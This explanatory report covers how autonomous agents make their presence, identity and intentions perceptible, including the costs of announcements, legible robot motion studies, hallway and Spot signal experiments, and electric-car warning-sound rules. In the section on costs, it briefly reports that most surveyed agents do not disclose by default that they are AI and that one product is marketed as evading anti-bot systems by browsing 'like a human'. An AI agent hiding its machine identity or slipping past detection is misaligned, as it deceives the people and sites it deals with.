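# Making Autonomous Agents' Actions Perceptible to the People Around Them

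## What an agent can announce, to whom, and at what cost

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little or no step-by-step human direction, such as a delivery robot, a driverless taxi or a program that books flights or writes software. Many agents replace an engine that people could hear or an operator they could see, which made people aware of what was happening without anyone planning it. An announcement is any signal, such as a sound, light, message or movement, that makes an agent's presence, identity, intention or action perceptible to a person. Engineers and lawmakers now have to decide when agents should make announcements, and whether to accept announcements that make an agent slower, noisier or less effective.

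Passenger elevators ran without operators long before taxis ran without drivers. An operator used to stand in the car, work the doors and bring the car level with each floor by hand. Manufacturers had an automatic version by about 1900, but Henn (2015), in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, recounts that passengers walked in, saw nobody at the controls and walked out again. The historian Lee Gray describes in Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* how Westinghouse, an elevator manufacturer, tried a recorded "Phantom Voice" as a substitute for the operator in the summer of 1954. It was installed in one of the ten automatic elevators of a new office building in New York, where a tape machine played messages through a loudspeaker in the car in response to particular events. A passenger who pressed no button heard a request to press one. When the car stopped on its way up,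 the people waiting heard "Going up!" Anyone who pushed the emergency button heard why the car had stopped and how to restart it.

Henn credits the voice and the red stop button with helping to win the public over. Advertisements showing children and grandmothers at the buttons also helped, as did a 1945 operators' strike that had given building owners a strong reason to want automatic cars, so nobody can say how much the voice contributed by itself. The voice also had a drawback. *The New Yorker*'s reporter, who rode the Westinghouse elevator, would have preferred a silent one, other things being equal, and expected owners to switch the voice off once tenants were brave enough to push their own buttons.

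### Five things and four audiences

An agent can make five things perceptible:

- its presence, meaning that something is there at all
- its machine identity, meaning that it is a machine and not a person
- its intention, meaning what it will do next
- its current action
- its past actions

An agent can announce its presence, its identity or its next action without announcing the others. A pedestrian who hears an electric car's hum knows that a car is near, but not whether anyone is driving it. A chatbot can state that it is a machine without letting the customer know what it is about to order. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are non-binding guidance on the EU's AI Act, an agent should disclose two parts of its identity, namely that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts.

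Four parties may need to know what an agent is doing or has done. A bystander is a person, such as a pedestrian, who is near the agent but did not ask for its service. A counterpart is a person or organisation the agent deals with on someone's behalf, such as a customer or a website. A supervisor is responsible for noticing the agent's errors and stepping in. An investigator has to work out afterwards what happened.

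*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar division for a draft engineering standard on transparency. Its five groups are users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5, and a machine can score well on one and badly on another. Counterparts have no scale of their own, a gap that is more noticeable now that programs negotiate and buy things.

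The same paper specifies an imaginary cleaning robot for hospitals. It is designed to be obviously a machine, and its lights and sounds indicate what it is doing at any moment. Physical cues show where its sensors are. The robot logs its high-level decisions for accident investigators. Winfield and colleagues do not require it to log the reasons for those decisions, because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn.

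| | Bystander | Counterpart | Supervisor | Later investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | A quiet electric car emits a sound at low speed | | A screen lists the agents at work on a company's systems | |
| Machine identity | A lamp shows that an automated system is driving | A phone bot opens the call by stating that it is a machine | | A payment record names the agent that paid |
| Intention | A robot turns early towards the door it will use | A delivery agent sends a customer its arrival time | A coding agent asks before it deletes a folder | |
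| Current action | A light shows that a robot is cleaning | | A cockpit display shows that the autopilot is correcting for a fault | |
| Past actions | | A message lists the changes to a customer's order | A coding agent reports which files it changed | A recorder keeps a robot's sensor readings and commands |

The empty cells mark pairings that seldom matter. For example, someone who has stepped out of a robot's way has little need to know its history, and a customer already talking to a bot doesn't need a signal that the bot is there.

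An announcement also has to reach its audience. The European Commission does not accept a disclosure that appears only in terms and conditions, or a digital mark that people cannot perceive at the moment of contact. When to disclose is less settled. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) argues that, at a minimum, a conversational AI should state plainly what it is whenever a user asks whether it is an AI or a human. This adds almost no burden to conversations where nobody asks, but it doesn't help a pedestrian who has their back to a silent car and so has no reason to ask.

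### The costs and who bears them

Developers often leave announcements out. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found no documentation that 21 of them disclose by default that they are AI. Part of the reason, plausibly, is that announcements have several kinds of drawbacks, which affect different people.

The most obvious drawback of announcing an action is the time and energy it takes. A robot that takes a longer path so that people can tell where it is going uses more battery and arrives later, which is worse for its owner and customers. In an extreme case, Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of every motor vehicle, which limited the vehicle to walking speed. Walsh (2015) points out in *Turing's Red Flag* that the law restricted motor vehicles more than was needed for safety and that the railways profited from it.

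An announcement can also make an agent worse at its job. Customers may hang up once they know they are talking to a bot, and websites may block an agent that identifies itself. The agent's operator and whoever sent it bear the loss. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* mentions one product, BrowserUse, that is marketed as getting past anti-bot systems and browsing "like a human", so going unnoticed evidently has commercial value.

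Noise has already led to a lawsuit. In November 2024 the driverless-taxi company Waymo began charging cars at two lots in Santa Monica, California. *The noisy self-driving EVs of Santa Monica* (Ferris, 2025) notes that electric cars are usually silent, but residents complained that Waymo's beeped nonstop as they moved around the lots. A neighbour's petition called the reversing sound "an incessant disturbance", and Waymo replied that the noise met local standards, according to KABC's *Change.org petition calls on Waymo to cut down noise* (2025). On 27 July 2026 a judge barred the company from operating the lots between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute* (Hall, 2026) reports that a court has since suspended the order while Waymo appeals. The case shows that warning sounds can disturb neighbours at night, but residents also complained of humming, flashing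 lights, late-night workers and traffic in the alley, so it doesn't isolate the harm done by the beeping.

Signals also take attention. Each one requires somebody, usually a supervisor or a counterpart, to look up, read or decide. When signals are frequent and rarely matter, people respond to them less, which is known as alert fatigue. A developer who adds a needless notice therefore makes people less likely to respond to other developers' notices that matter. The European Commission has the same worry about notices on screens, and asks for disclosures to be proportionate to the context, partly to avoid "banner blindness".

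An agent's announcements can reduce the privacy of the people it carries, serves or passes. Walsh wants driverless cars to broadcast their location and speed to nearby vehicles, and accepts that this needs safeguards for the occupants. Winfield and colleagues give the example of a robot teddy bear whose explanations of its behaviour might reveal personal information about the child who owns it.

Finally, others can exploit what an agent reveals. One benefit Walsh sees in marking driverless cars is that other motorists could rely on them not to pull out aggressively at a four-way junction. But an impatient driver could use the same knowledge to push in first every time, delaying the marked car's passengers. Openness can also help attackers; Winfield and colleagues note that lack of transparency is often a first line of defence in security.

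Contracts partly determine who is responsible for disclosing an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that platforms selling agents to businesses generally leave it to those businesses to tell people they are dealing with an AI.

### When an announcement pays

A simple test puts these considerations side by side. It is an illustration, and the numbers below are invented. An announcement pays when

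Signals are worthwhile when the harm they can be expected to prevent is greater than the burden of all the signals. The expected harm prevented is the number of cases in which someone must react, multiplied by the chance that the signal produces the reaction and by the harm avoided in each case.

The second term covers only reactions that the signal causes, so a person who had already seen the robot and would have moved anyway doesn't count toward it.

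Suppose a robot makes 1,000 runs down a corridor and sounds a chime on each. Each chime takes half a second, or 500 seconds in all. In 20 of the runs someone has to step aside, which prevents 60 seconds of blockage. If people respond to the chime half the time, it saves 20 × 0.5 × 60 = 600 seconds, a net gain of 100 seconds. If they grow used to it and respond 30% of the time, it saves only 360 seconds, a net loss of 140. The chime breaks even at a response rate of about 42%.

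A modest change in how people respond can therefore reverse the answer, and the response is the term designers know least about. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), a study of robots in a hallway, observes that distraction may limit how far a robot's movement can influence the people around it. It also criticises earlier experiments in which people only watched a robot move. People in a real corridor are also walking and adjusting to the robot, so a response rate from volunteers who sit and watch is a poor guide to the rate to use in the formula.

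Sending fewer signals can help even if the robot chooses imperfectly when to send them. If it chimes only on 100 runs in which a meeting is likely, and those include all 20 that matter, the time lost drops to 50 seconds and even a 30% response leaves a net gain of 310 seconds. If those runs include only 10 of the 20, the same response rate saves 180 seconds, which is still more than the 50 lost. People would probably also respond more often to a chime that usually meant something, though these figures don't include that effect.

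The size of the harm matters just as much. If the harm is a broken hip rather than a minute's blockage, almost any signal that works at all will pass the test, so a chime that looks wasteful in an office corridor may be easy to justify beside a road. But the test is then comparing an injury to one person with half-seconds of annoyance to many others, and the result depends mostly on the common unit chosen to measure both.

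### What the sum leaves out

Adding up seconds assumes that one person's gain can cancel another's loss. In Santa Monica, the reversing sound may protect the workers who service the cars, and Waymo benefits from fewer accidents, but the neighbours get no benefit. When the judge granted the injunction, the harm to the residents outweighed the harm to the company, which could still offer night rides in cars charged by day, according to the City of Santa Monica's *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations* (2026). Residents had suggested the less drastic step of turning the reversing sound down inside the company's own lots and keeping it at normal volume in public places, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Waymo charging station is driving complaints from neighbors*. That would disturb the neighbours less without weakening the warning where strangers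 need it.

The other omission, which is harder to repair, is that people may have a right to know that an agent is there, or that they are dealing with a machine, whatever the balance of costs. Walsh thought the red flag law was bad but saw a sound principle in it, that until society had adjusted to the new technology, "the public had a right to be forewarned of potential dangers". That right would lapse as people got used to the machines, much as *The New Yorker* expected the elevator voice to fall silent. The European Commission's reasons would not lapse, because it appeals to informed decisions, personal autonomy and human dignity, which people need just as much once a technology is familiar.

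Philosophers have debated this mostly in relation to explanations of automated decisions. In *The right to explanation*, Vredenburgh defends such a right, arguing that people need to be able to represent their own interests to those who make decisions about them, and to fit their conduct to the rules. On this account, the burden of providing explanations must be tolerable, but nobody has to show that each explanation is worth the effort of producing it.

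*No right to an explanation* takes the opposing view that, in most cases, such a right is unnecessary, impossible to obtain, or a poor way to get what its defenders want. The impossibility objection is weaker against simple notice, since a lamp on a car requires no account of how its software reached a decision. The objection that notice is unnecessary is stronger, and EU law accommodates it by exempting interactions whose artificial nature is obvious.

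*Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2025) disputes a different argument that would also apply to notice. Patients cannot refuse a machine's involvement in their care if nobody tells them about it, so a right to refuse seems to imply a right to know. The paper argues that such a right to refuse is implausibly broad and asks too much of clinicians. But all of its cases involve a human clinician in the decision, while a pedestrian in front of a driverless car has no such person to rely on.

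At a 30% response rate, the chime in the corridor loses 140 seconds over 1,000 runs, so by the test it should be switched off. But someone who thinks people have a right to know when a robot is coming up behind them would leave it on, and could reasonably accept the lost time.

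## Robots that move so that people can tell their goal

A robot can change how it moves to show people what it is about to do. In a corridor, for example, it can swing to one side early so that people can see which way it will pass. Unlike a chime, this makes no noise and needs no extra equipment, but the robot usually has to take a longer path. Roboticists have a mathematical model of how people guess a robot's goal from its movement, and they use it to work out which detours help and when a detour starts to confuse people.

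### Predictable and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguished two properties that other roboticists had tended to treat as one. A movement is predictable if it closely matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the start of the movement.

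Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this with handwriting. People write a diary in their quick everyday handwriting, as a friend would expect, but form their letters more carefully when somebody else has to read them.

Predictability and legibility conflict when a scene is ambiguous. Suppose two cups stand close together and a robot reaches for the one on the right. Anyone who knows the goal expects a straight reach, but for most of the way it looks much like a straight reach for the left-hand cup. If the hand swings out to the right first, an observer can rule out the left-hand cup early, but the swing will look odd to someone who already knew the goal. With only one cup on the table, the direct reach is both predictable and legible.

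### How an observer guesses the goal

The model assumes that people expect a robot to move efficiently, which means at low cost. The cost might simply be the length of the path. The observer has seen the robot's hand move from its start S to its present position Q, and estimates the probability of each possible goal G as follows:

P(G | path from S to Q) ∝ [exp(−C(S to Q) − V(Q to G)) / exp(−V(S to G))] × P(G)

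The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer works out the right-hand side for every goal and then scales the results so that they add up to 1. The terms are:

- C(S to Q), the cost of the path so far
- V(Q to G), the cost of the cheapest way to finish, going from Q to the goal
- V(S to G), the cost of the cheapest way to the goal from the start, which stops the model from favouring nearby goals just because they are cheap to reach
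- P(G), the prior, meaning how probable the goal seemed before the robot moved

Each extra unit of cost makes a path about 2.7 times less probable, because exp(−x) shrinks by that factor whenever x grows by 1. The fraction in square brackets is therefore close to 1 for a goal that the hand is approaching directly, and close to 0 for a goal to which the path taken so far would be a long detour.

Suppose a robot's hand starts at (0, 0), the cups are at (0.2, 1) and (−0.2, 1), and the cost of a path is 10 times its length. The robot is reaching for the right-hand cup, and the observer gives each cup a prior of 0.5. Halfway along the straight path, the hand is at (0.1, 0.5). The remaining cost is 5.10 to the right-hand cup and 5.83 to the left-hand cup. The cost so far is the same whichever cup is the goal, and both cups are equally far from the start, so those terms cancel. The difference of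 0.73 makes the right-hand cup exp(0.73) ≈ 2.08 times as probable as the left-hand one, so its probability is 2.08 / 3.08, or about 0.68.

If the hand instead passes through (0.3, 0.5), the cost to reach the right-hand cup from there is still 5.10, but the cost to reach the left-hand cup is now 7.07. The difference of 1.97 gives the right-hand cup a probability of about 0.88. The whole path is 1.093 long instead of 1.020, about 7% longer.

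The observer's prior expectation can make the goal as clear as a detour does. If the observer had heard somebody ask for the right-hand cup, and so began with a probability of 0.8 for that cup, the straight path would raise that probability to 0.89 by the halfway point. A robot therefore gains little by exaggerating its motion for people who already have a good idea of what it is doing.

### Scoring a whole path

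The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal over the whole movement, with more weight on early moments:

Legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) × f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

A common choice for the weight is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. The weight falls to zero at the end, when the hand is at the cup and everyone can see that the cup is the goal.

The table applies the score to the two cups. To keep the arithmetic short, it samples each path at the start and at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way, with weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. For a detour, it assumes that the hand is halfway along the first leg at the quarter point and halfway along the second at the three-quarter point. The straight path scores (0.5 × 1 + 0.56 × 0.75 + 0.68 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.25) / 2.5, or 0.59.

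| Path to the right-hand cup | Probability at ¼ | At ½ | At ¾ | Legibility | Total cost | Extra length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 10.2 | none |
| Through (0.3, 0.5) | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 10.9 | 7% |
| Through (0.5, 0.5) | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 12.9 | 27% |
| Through (1, 0.5) | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 20.6 | 102% |

With the smallest detour, the observer is as confident about the robot's goal a quarter of the way along as they would be halfway along the straight path. Larger detours keep raising the score, but each gain requires a much larger increase in the detour than the one before.

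*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) describes an algorithm that automatically finds paths that make a robot's goal clear. It starts from the predictable path and repeatedly bends it in whichever direction raises its legibility score. The algorithm learns no explicit rule to exaggerate, but it exaggerates the robot's movements because that raises the score. Animators have long exaggerated movements to make them clear.

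### Limiting the exaggeration

The score includes no limit at which the algorithm should stop. In the table, a path twice as long as necessary still scores best. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that the algorithm can make a path arbitrarily unpredictable with the cost function used in the experiments, which is based on squared speed instead of distance.

The model's observer can only choose between the listed goals, so the probabilities of the two cups add up to 1 however strange the path is. But a real person might decide that the robot has broken down or is going somewhere else.

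Dragan and Srinivasa therefore add a limit, which they call a trust region. When the algorithm raises the legibility score, it may use only paths whose total cost is at most β. In the example, setting β to 11 would allow the detour through (0.3, 0.5) and forbid the two longer ones. The limit keeps the robot away from paths where the model is wrong, but it doesn't correct the model, and somebody still has to find a suitable β for each situation.

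In some scenes, a robot can do little to make its motion more legible. If it reaches for the middle of three objects in a row, a swing to either side suggests one of the others, so the straight path is already the most legible. Legibility can also conflict with other aims. Near an obstacle, the algorithm may bring the hand closer to it than people expect, because that helps to distinguish one goal from another.

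### Tests with people watching videos

The 2013 experiment used videos of three characters, each reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. The characters were a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB, and a human actor whose head the researchers cropped out so that viewers could not follow the actor's gaze. Each character made two movements, one more predictable and the other more legible according to the model. The researchers recruited 432 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and discarded the answers of those who failed an attention check.

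Participants who knew the goal drew the path they expected, watched the video and rated from 1 to 7 how well the movement matched their drawing. On average, they rated the predictable movements 0.8 points higher than the legible ones. The other participants didn't know the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they could tell what it was. A wrong answer scored 0, and a right answer scored more the earlier it came. The legible movements averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. Both differences were statistically significant but small, with the type of movement explaining about 2% of the variation in each measure.

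HERB was an exception, because people found its legible reach at least as predictable as its straight one. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach, they got five different answers. One thought the robot would move one joint at a time, and another thought it would push against the second object to steady itself. The model depends on what people expect a robot to minimise, and they don't agree on this for an unfamiliar machine. The paper counts the human actor's results as confirming the prediction, but it reports a p-value of 0.28 for that comparison, which is either a misprint or not significant.

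Expectations can change quickly, though. Dragan's doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, reports a follow-up in which 16 people first watched HERB make a different reach. Afterward, 70% chose the straight reach as closer to what they expected.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the trust region with another 320 people, of whom 297 gave usable answers. Each person watched the dot follow one of seven paths, ranging from the straight path to one with a β of 320, and stopped the video on recognising the goal. Legibility rose until β reached 40 and then levelled off, without the significant fall that the researchers had expected from too much exaggeration. At a β of 320, people tended to answer either near the start or near the end, so the researchers could learn little from the scores about what people thought in between.

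Too much exaggeration does confuse people, but the researchers needed a second test, designed for the purpose, to detect this. They showed 90 people only the first half of a path and asked for the goal. People who saw the path with a β of 40 were right more often, and more confident, than people who saw either the straight path or the most exaggerated one. Those who saw the most exaggerated path were also much more likely to think that the dot was heading for neither object.

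### Working beside a robot

Dragan's thesis describes a test more realistic than watching videos: 18 people prepared tea orders with the robot HERB. HERB reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients from colour-coded bins. Everyone worked with three kinds of motion: legible, predictable and "functional", which came from a planner that avoids collisions but ignores how the movement looks. Each round had four orders, and the third was the main test because the cups it involved stood close together.

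On that order, people recognised the cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were quicker. But they did not finish the order significantly sooner. Some guessed correctly and then looked back at the robot to check, which used up part of the time they had gained. When the cups stood far apart, legible motion didn't help people recognise the goal sooner.

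Twelve of the 18 participants preferred the legible motion, but its ratings for fluency, trust and safety weren't significantly higher than those for predictable motion. Functional motion did clearly worse than both. One participant called out "Wait for me!" while hurrying to catch up with the robot. Dragan had chosen the least legible of several paths that the functional planner produced, so the experiment probably exaggerates how bad such motion usually is.

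Participants also tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable than the predictable motion. Some misremembered the straight reach as going towards the wrong cup at first. Dragan suggests that people who need to know the goal come to see whatever motion helps them as natural. If so, the conflict between legibility and predictability may matter less to a robot's co-workers than the mathematics implies.

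Dragan gave all of HERB's movements the same duration to make the comparison fair, so the study couldn't measure how much a detour would slow the robot down.

### Where the observer stands

The model assumes that the observer knows exactly where the robot's hand is. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa object in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* that people see a robot from a particular place. A swing to the right is obvious from across the table but barely visible to someone sitting beside the robot. A person with a robot arm mounted on their wheelchair would have a similarly restricted view.

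To account for the observer's viewpoint, the robot projects the path and the objects onto the observer's field of view and calculates the costs there. From the side, a farther bottle appears higher up, so the robot exaggerates its movement upwards instead of sideways. If something hides part of the path, the robot exaggerates only the parts that the observer can see.

Both changes improved legibility in online tests with a simple dot, one with 94 usable responses and the other with 196. The researchers then tested a simulated robot arm, seen from two angles, with 278 responses. On average, people identified the goal correctly 20% of the time when the path ignored their viewpoint and 44% of the time when it took their viewpoint into account. Even 44% is below the 50% expected from choosing between the two bottles at random. Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that an arm's movement may not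 be enough from some angles, and suggest moving the robot's head and torso as well.

A path that shows a robot's goal to people in one position may not show it to people in another, so a robot in a public place with people on all sides has to make its goal clearer to some of them than to others.

### Whether a straight path is just as clear

Some researchers doubt that robots need to exaggerate their movements. *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions* (Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier study in which straight movements conveyed a robot's goal better than curved ones. It also cites a 2016 comparison by Bodden and colleagues, in which simpler movements could be as expressive as legible ones, depending on how humanlike the robot was.

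Kebüde and colleagues studied how people make the goal of a reach clear to an observer. They asked 14 people to reach for one of two bottles in two rounds, one with an observer and one without, and varied which came first. In the observed round, people had to show which bottle they had chosen by movement alone. Their reaches took 750 milliseconds instead of 650, and they opened their hand earlier in the movement. They often changed their grip too, for example by taking a bottle from the top instead of the side, but they rarely exaggerated the path of their hand.

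In a second experiment, 30 people watched 96 videos of a simulated robot that used different combinations of these cues. They stopped each video when they thought they knew the goal. The score was the fraction of the video they had watched, or 1 if they guessed wrong, so lower was better. The average was 0.53 with no cues. Exaggeration alone raised it to 0.63, while a slower reach combined with a change of grip lowered it to 0.46. All four cues together, including exaggeration, gave the best average, 0.44.

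The videos may be partly to blame. Kebüde and colleagues suggest that people had trouble judging depth on a flat screen and saw the robot from only one viewpoint. This can't be the whole explanation, since the camera looked across the table at the robot, a viewpoint from which Nikolaidis and colleagues expect a sideways swing to work well. Another possible explanation is that the exaggeration was different. Kebüde and colleagues based the robot's path on one participant's movements, whereas Dragan and Srinivasa use the positions of the objects to calculate how far the robot should swing.

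The model still holds given these replies, but exaggeration is not always the best signal, since a robot that can change its grip or speed may not need a longer path to show its goal.

### When a robot helps someone to reach

Robot arms for people with motor impairments often combine the user's joystick commands with automatic help. The software estimates what the user wants and steers the arm towards it. If two objects lie in the same direction, the user can't tell whether the software has identified the right one, so they keep steering even when they could let go.

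Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, adapted legible motion to this problem. At each moment, their software scores possible movements higher for approaching the estimated goal and for differing from movements towards any other goal. It also takes more control from the user as it becomes more certain of the goal and the robot gets closer to it.

In the first test, 20 people steered a dot towards one of two neighbouring targets on a screen. The program paused halfway and asked whether the system had understood them. People said yes in 38% of trials with ordinary assistance, 96% with a moderate amount of legible motion, and 99% with a large amount. They also had to name the target that the software had identified. They were right 54% of the time with ordinary assistance, little better than chance, and 96% and 99% of the time with moderate and large amounts of legible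 motion.

On average, people found the larger amount of legibility more intuitive, but they rated the collaboration no better than with the moderate amount, and some found the system too assertive.

In the second test, 15 people used a joystick and a real robot arm to reach for one of two small boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible motion raised the average trial time from 9.91 to 11.13 seconds, an increase of 12%, and no participant was faster with it on average. It also reduced users' effort, measured as the average strength of the joystick input at each moment, by 27%. Because the trials lasted longer, the total input over a trial fell by less, roughly 18%.

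The person who waits the extra 1.2 seconds also benefits by steering less, whereas the neighbours of Waymo's car park were inconvenienced for somebody else's benefit. Liu and colleagues argue that users with motor impairments would accept the delay, which seems plausible, but they don't describe any of their participants as having such an impairment. They also didn't test what happens when the software is confident but wrong. Legible motion might help the user notice the mistake sooner, but the software would also be taking more control at that moment, which would make the mistake harder to correct.

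### Passing people in a hallway

Someone who meets a robot in a hallway needs to know which side it will pass on, not its destination. In the first experiment of *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, 45 people walked back and forth along a hallway 2 metres wide while a wheeled robot came towards them. Each participant encountered the robot running five versions of its software. One version made the robot's destination clear, three made its passing side clear, and one was not designed to make either clear.

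Of the three that signalled a side, one picked the side at random and kept to it. Another chose the side that the person seemed less likely to take. The third, called Social Momentum, reinforced whichever way the robot and the person were already starting to pass each other.

| What the robot's movement made clear | Seconds before the closest point at which a comfortable pass was assured | Robot's share of the avoiding | Competence rating (1 to 9) |
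|---|---|---|---|
| Passing side, Social Momentum | 1.63 | 23% | 5.75 |
| Passing side, chosen to suit the person | 1.16 | 19% | 5.66 |
| Passing side, chosen at random | 1.22 | 18% | 5.05 |
| Nothing | 0.28 | 14% | 5.05 |
| Destination | 0.08 | 9% | 4.62 |

In a hallway, a robot that moved to make its destination clear did no better than one that didn't try to make anything clear. The efficient path to the far end is also the most legible one, so the robot drove down the middle, and participants complained that it ignored where they were. People changed speed less abruptly when the robot signalled which side it would pass on.

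The times in the table should be read with some caution. The researchers added this measure after seeing that people gave similar answers for all five versions when a planned questionnaire item asked whether they could tell quickly and accurately where the robot was heading. How much people's paths wavered and how much effort they reported didn't differ significantly either. The times also depend on the robot's own movement, so a robot that steers aside early gets a better time even if the person has understood nothing. Still, the robot did less than a quarter of the avoiding in every version, so people must have been responding to something.

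Politeness could also explain the result, since a robot that adapts to people also gets out of their way. The random version helps separate politeness from clarity. It took the side that people usually prefer in only about half of its encounters, yet it settled them almost a second earlier than the version that signalled nothing. But people didn't rate it as any more competent, so they seem to have given credit for adapting to them and not for clarity alone.

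The second experiment tested distracted people. Another 45 people walked the same hallway while listening to a spoken passage and answering questions about it on a phone. In the researchers' version of the observer model, the costs are divided by a number that grows as attention falls. In the two-cup example, dividing the costs by 4 would reduce the detour's 0.88 at the halfway point to 0.62.

Legible motion still helped distracted people. Their encounters settled 2.35 seconds before the closest point with Social Momentum and 1.78 seconds before it with the other adaptive version, compared with 0.81 seconds when the robot signalled nothing. But distracted people rated all three versions about the same, so their ratings alone would have been misleading. The researchers had predicted that legible motion would help distracted people more than attentive ones, but found no evidence of this.

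These results matter for the corridor chime because they suggest that a movement can affect people who are too busy to think about the robot. But the results come mostly from young adults at a university, who met one slow robot at a time and knew it was coming.

### Movement compared with lights, text and speech

A robot can also use signals other than its path to show what it will do next. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, compared several signals on Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. They made 78 short videos in which the robot turned, started moving, passed a pedestrian or met one at a crossing. They showed ten of the videos to each of 210 people online and asked what the robot would do next.

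| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | about 14% |
| Body movement, such as leaning or crouching | about 44% |
| Lights | about 58% |
| Speech | about 82% |
| Text on a display | about 88% |

Without a signal, people did no better than chance at picking the right answer from six options, yet they rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7. When the robot signalled with body movement, they were right three times as often but slightly less confident, at about 4.2. A robot that gives no signal can therefore leave people wrong but fairly confident, which is more dangerous than leaving them uncertain.

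People were no more accurate when signals that agreed were combined than with text or speech alone, so a robot that already speaks clearly may gain little by also flashing a light. People were less confident when signals contradicted each other than when they agreed. Differences in how much people trusted the robot were not statistically significant.

The comparison probably favours text and speech, because Cohen and colleagues enlarged the display in the videos and viewers heard no street noise. It is also somewhat unfair to movement, because the leans and crouches were fixed poses that nobody had optimised for legibility. The robot followed the same path whatever the signal, so the study doesn't show how a well-planned detour would compare with a spoken phrase.

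Even so, the gap between 44% and 82% is large enough that a robot with something important to tell a passer-by should probably say it in words. Speech only works if people understand the language, though, and everyone else within earshot has to hear it, as with the warning sounds of electric cars.

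## Warning sounds on quiet electric cars

Electric cars make much less noise at low speed than petrol or diesel cars. Many countries therefore require electric cars, and hybrids that can run on their electric motor alone, to warn pedestrians with an artificial sound when moving slowly. Regulators call the equipment that plays the sound an acoustic vehicle alerting system, or AVAS. These sounds have been used on public roads for several years, so the evidence about them includes casualty records as well as experiments.

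### What people lost with the engine

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards in the United States. Its *Minimum Sound Requirements for Hybrid and Electric Vehicles* (2016) reports that hybrid and electric cars without an added sound averaged 51.0 decibels at 10 km/h, against 58.7 for comparable conventional cars. (An increase of 10 decibels sounds roughly twice as loud.) The gap shrank to 3.4 decibels at 20 km/h and 2.0 at 30 km/h, because tyres and wind make most of the noise at higher speeds.

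Blind people had the most to lose from quiet cars. The National Federation of the Blind told NHTSA that a white cane or guide dog helps a person avoid obstacles, while hearing supplies most of the other information they need. Blind pedestrians listen to traffic to judge when to start crossing and to keep a straight line as they cross. If they hear an engine idling in a driveway, they wait because the car may pull out.

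NHTSA began working on the problem with engineers, carmakers and representatives of visually impaired people in 2007, and held a public meeting in 2008. It then played recordings of cars to 48 legally blind people. Against suburban background noise, they heard a conventional car approaching at 6 mph about 5.5 seconds (15 metres) before it would have reached them, but a hybrid in electric mode only about 3.3 seconds (9 metres) before. When the cars were slowing down, however, the listeners noticed the hybrids sooner, because their regenerative brakes made a distinctive sound.

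Crash data also suggested that hybrids were more likely to hit pedestrians, though the estimated difference shrank as the data improved. In NHTSA's first analysis, published in 2009, 0.92% of the hybrids involved in crashes had hit a pedestrian, compared with 0.64% of similar conventional cars. A larger analysis that allowed for driver age, city size and other factors estimated the risk for hybrids at 1.18 times that for conventional cars. NHTSA found no such excess in pedestrian deaths, most of which happen on faster roads where any car is audible.

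### What the rules require

The US Pedestrian Safety Enhancement Act of 2010, which became law in January 2011, directed NHTSA to require a sound that lets pedestrians discern a vehicle's "presence, direction, location, and operation". In response, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 141, which has applied to all new electric and hybrid light vehicles since March 2021.

Most other large car markets follow *Regulation No 138* (2017) of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), or rules close to it. Countries outside Europe also use UNECE's vehicle regulations. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 540/2014* (2014) required manufacturers to fit a warning sound to new types of electric and hybrid vehicle by July 2019 and to every new electric or hybrid vehicle by July 2021.

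| | US standard 141 | UN Regulation 138, original version |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds | Up to 30 km/h, and in reverse | Up to 20 km/h, and in reverse |
| Standing still | Sound required unless the car is in park | Sound optional |
| Minimum level | Set for each frequency band | 50 decibels overall at 10 km/h, 56 at 20 km/h and 47 in reverse, plus a minimum for each band |
| Maximum level | None | 75 decibels at 2 metres |
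| Frequency bands | Two or four separate bands | At least two bands, one of them no higher than 1,600 Hz |
| Cue to speed | Sound gets louder | Pitch rises |
| Driver's choice of sound | Forbidden | Allowed, if each sound complies |
| Off switch | Forbidden | Temporary pause allowed |

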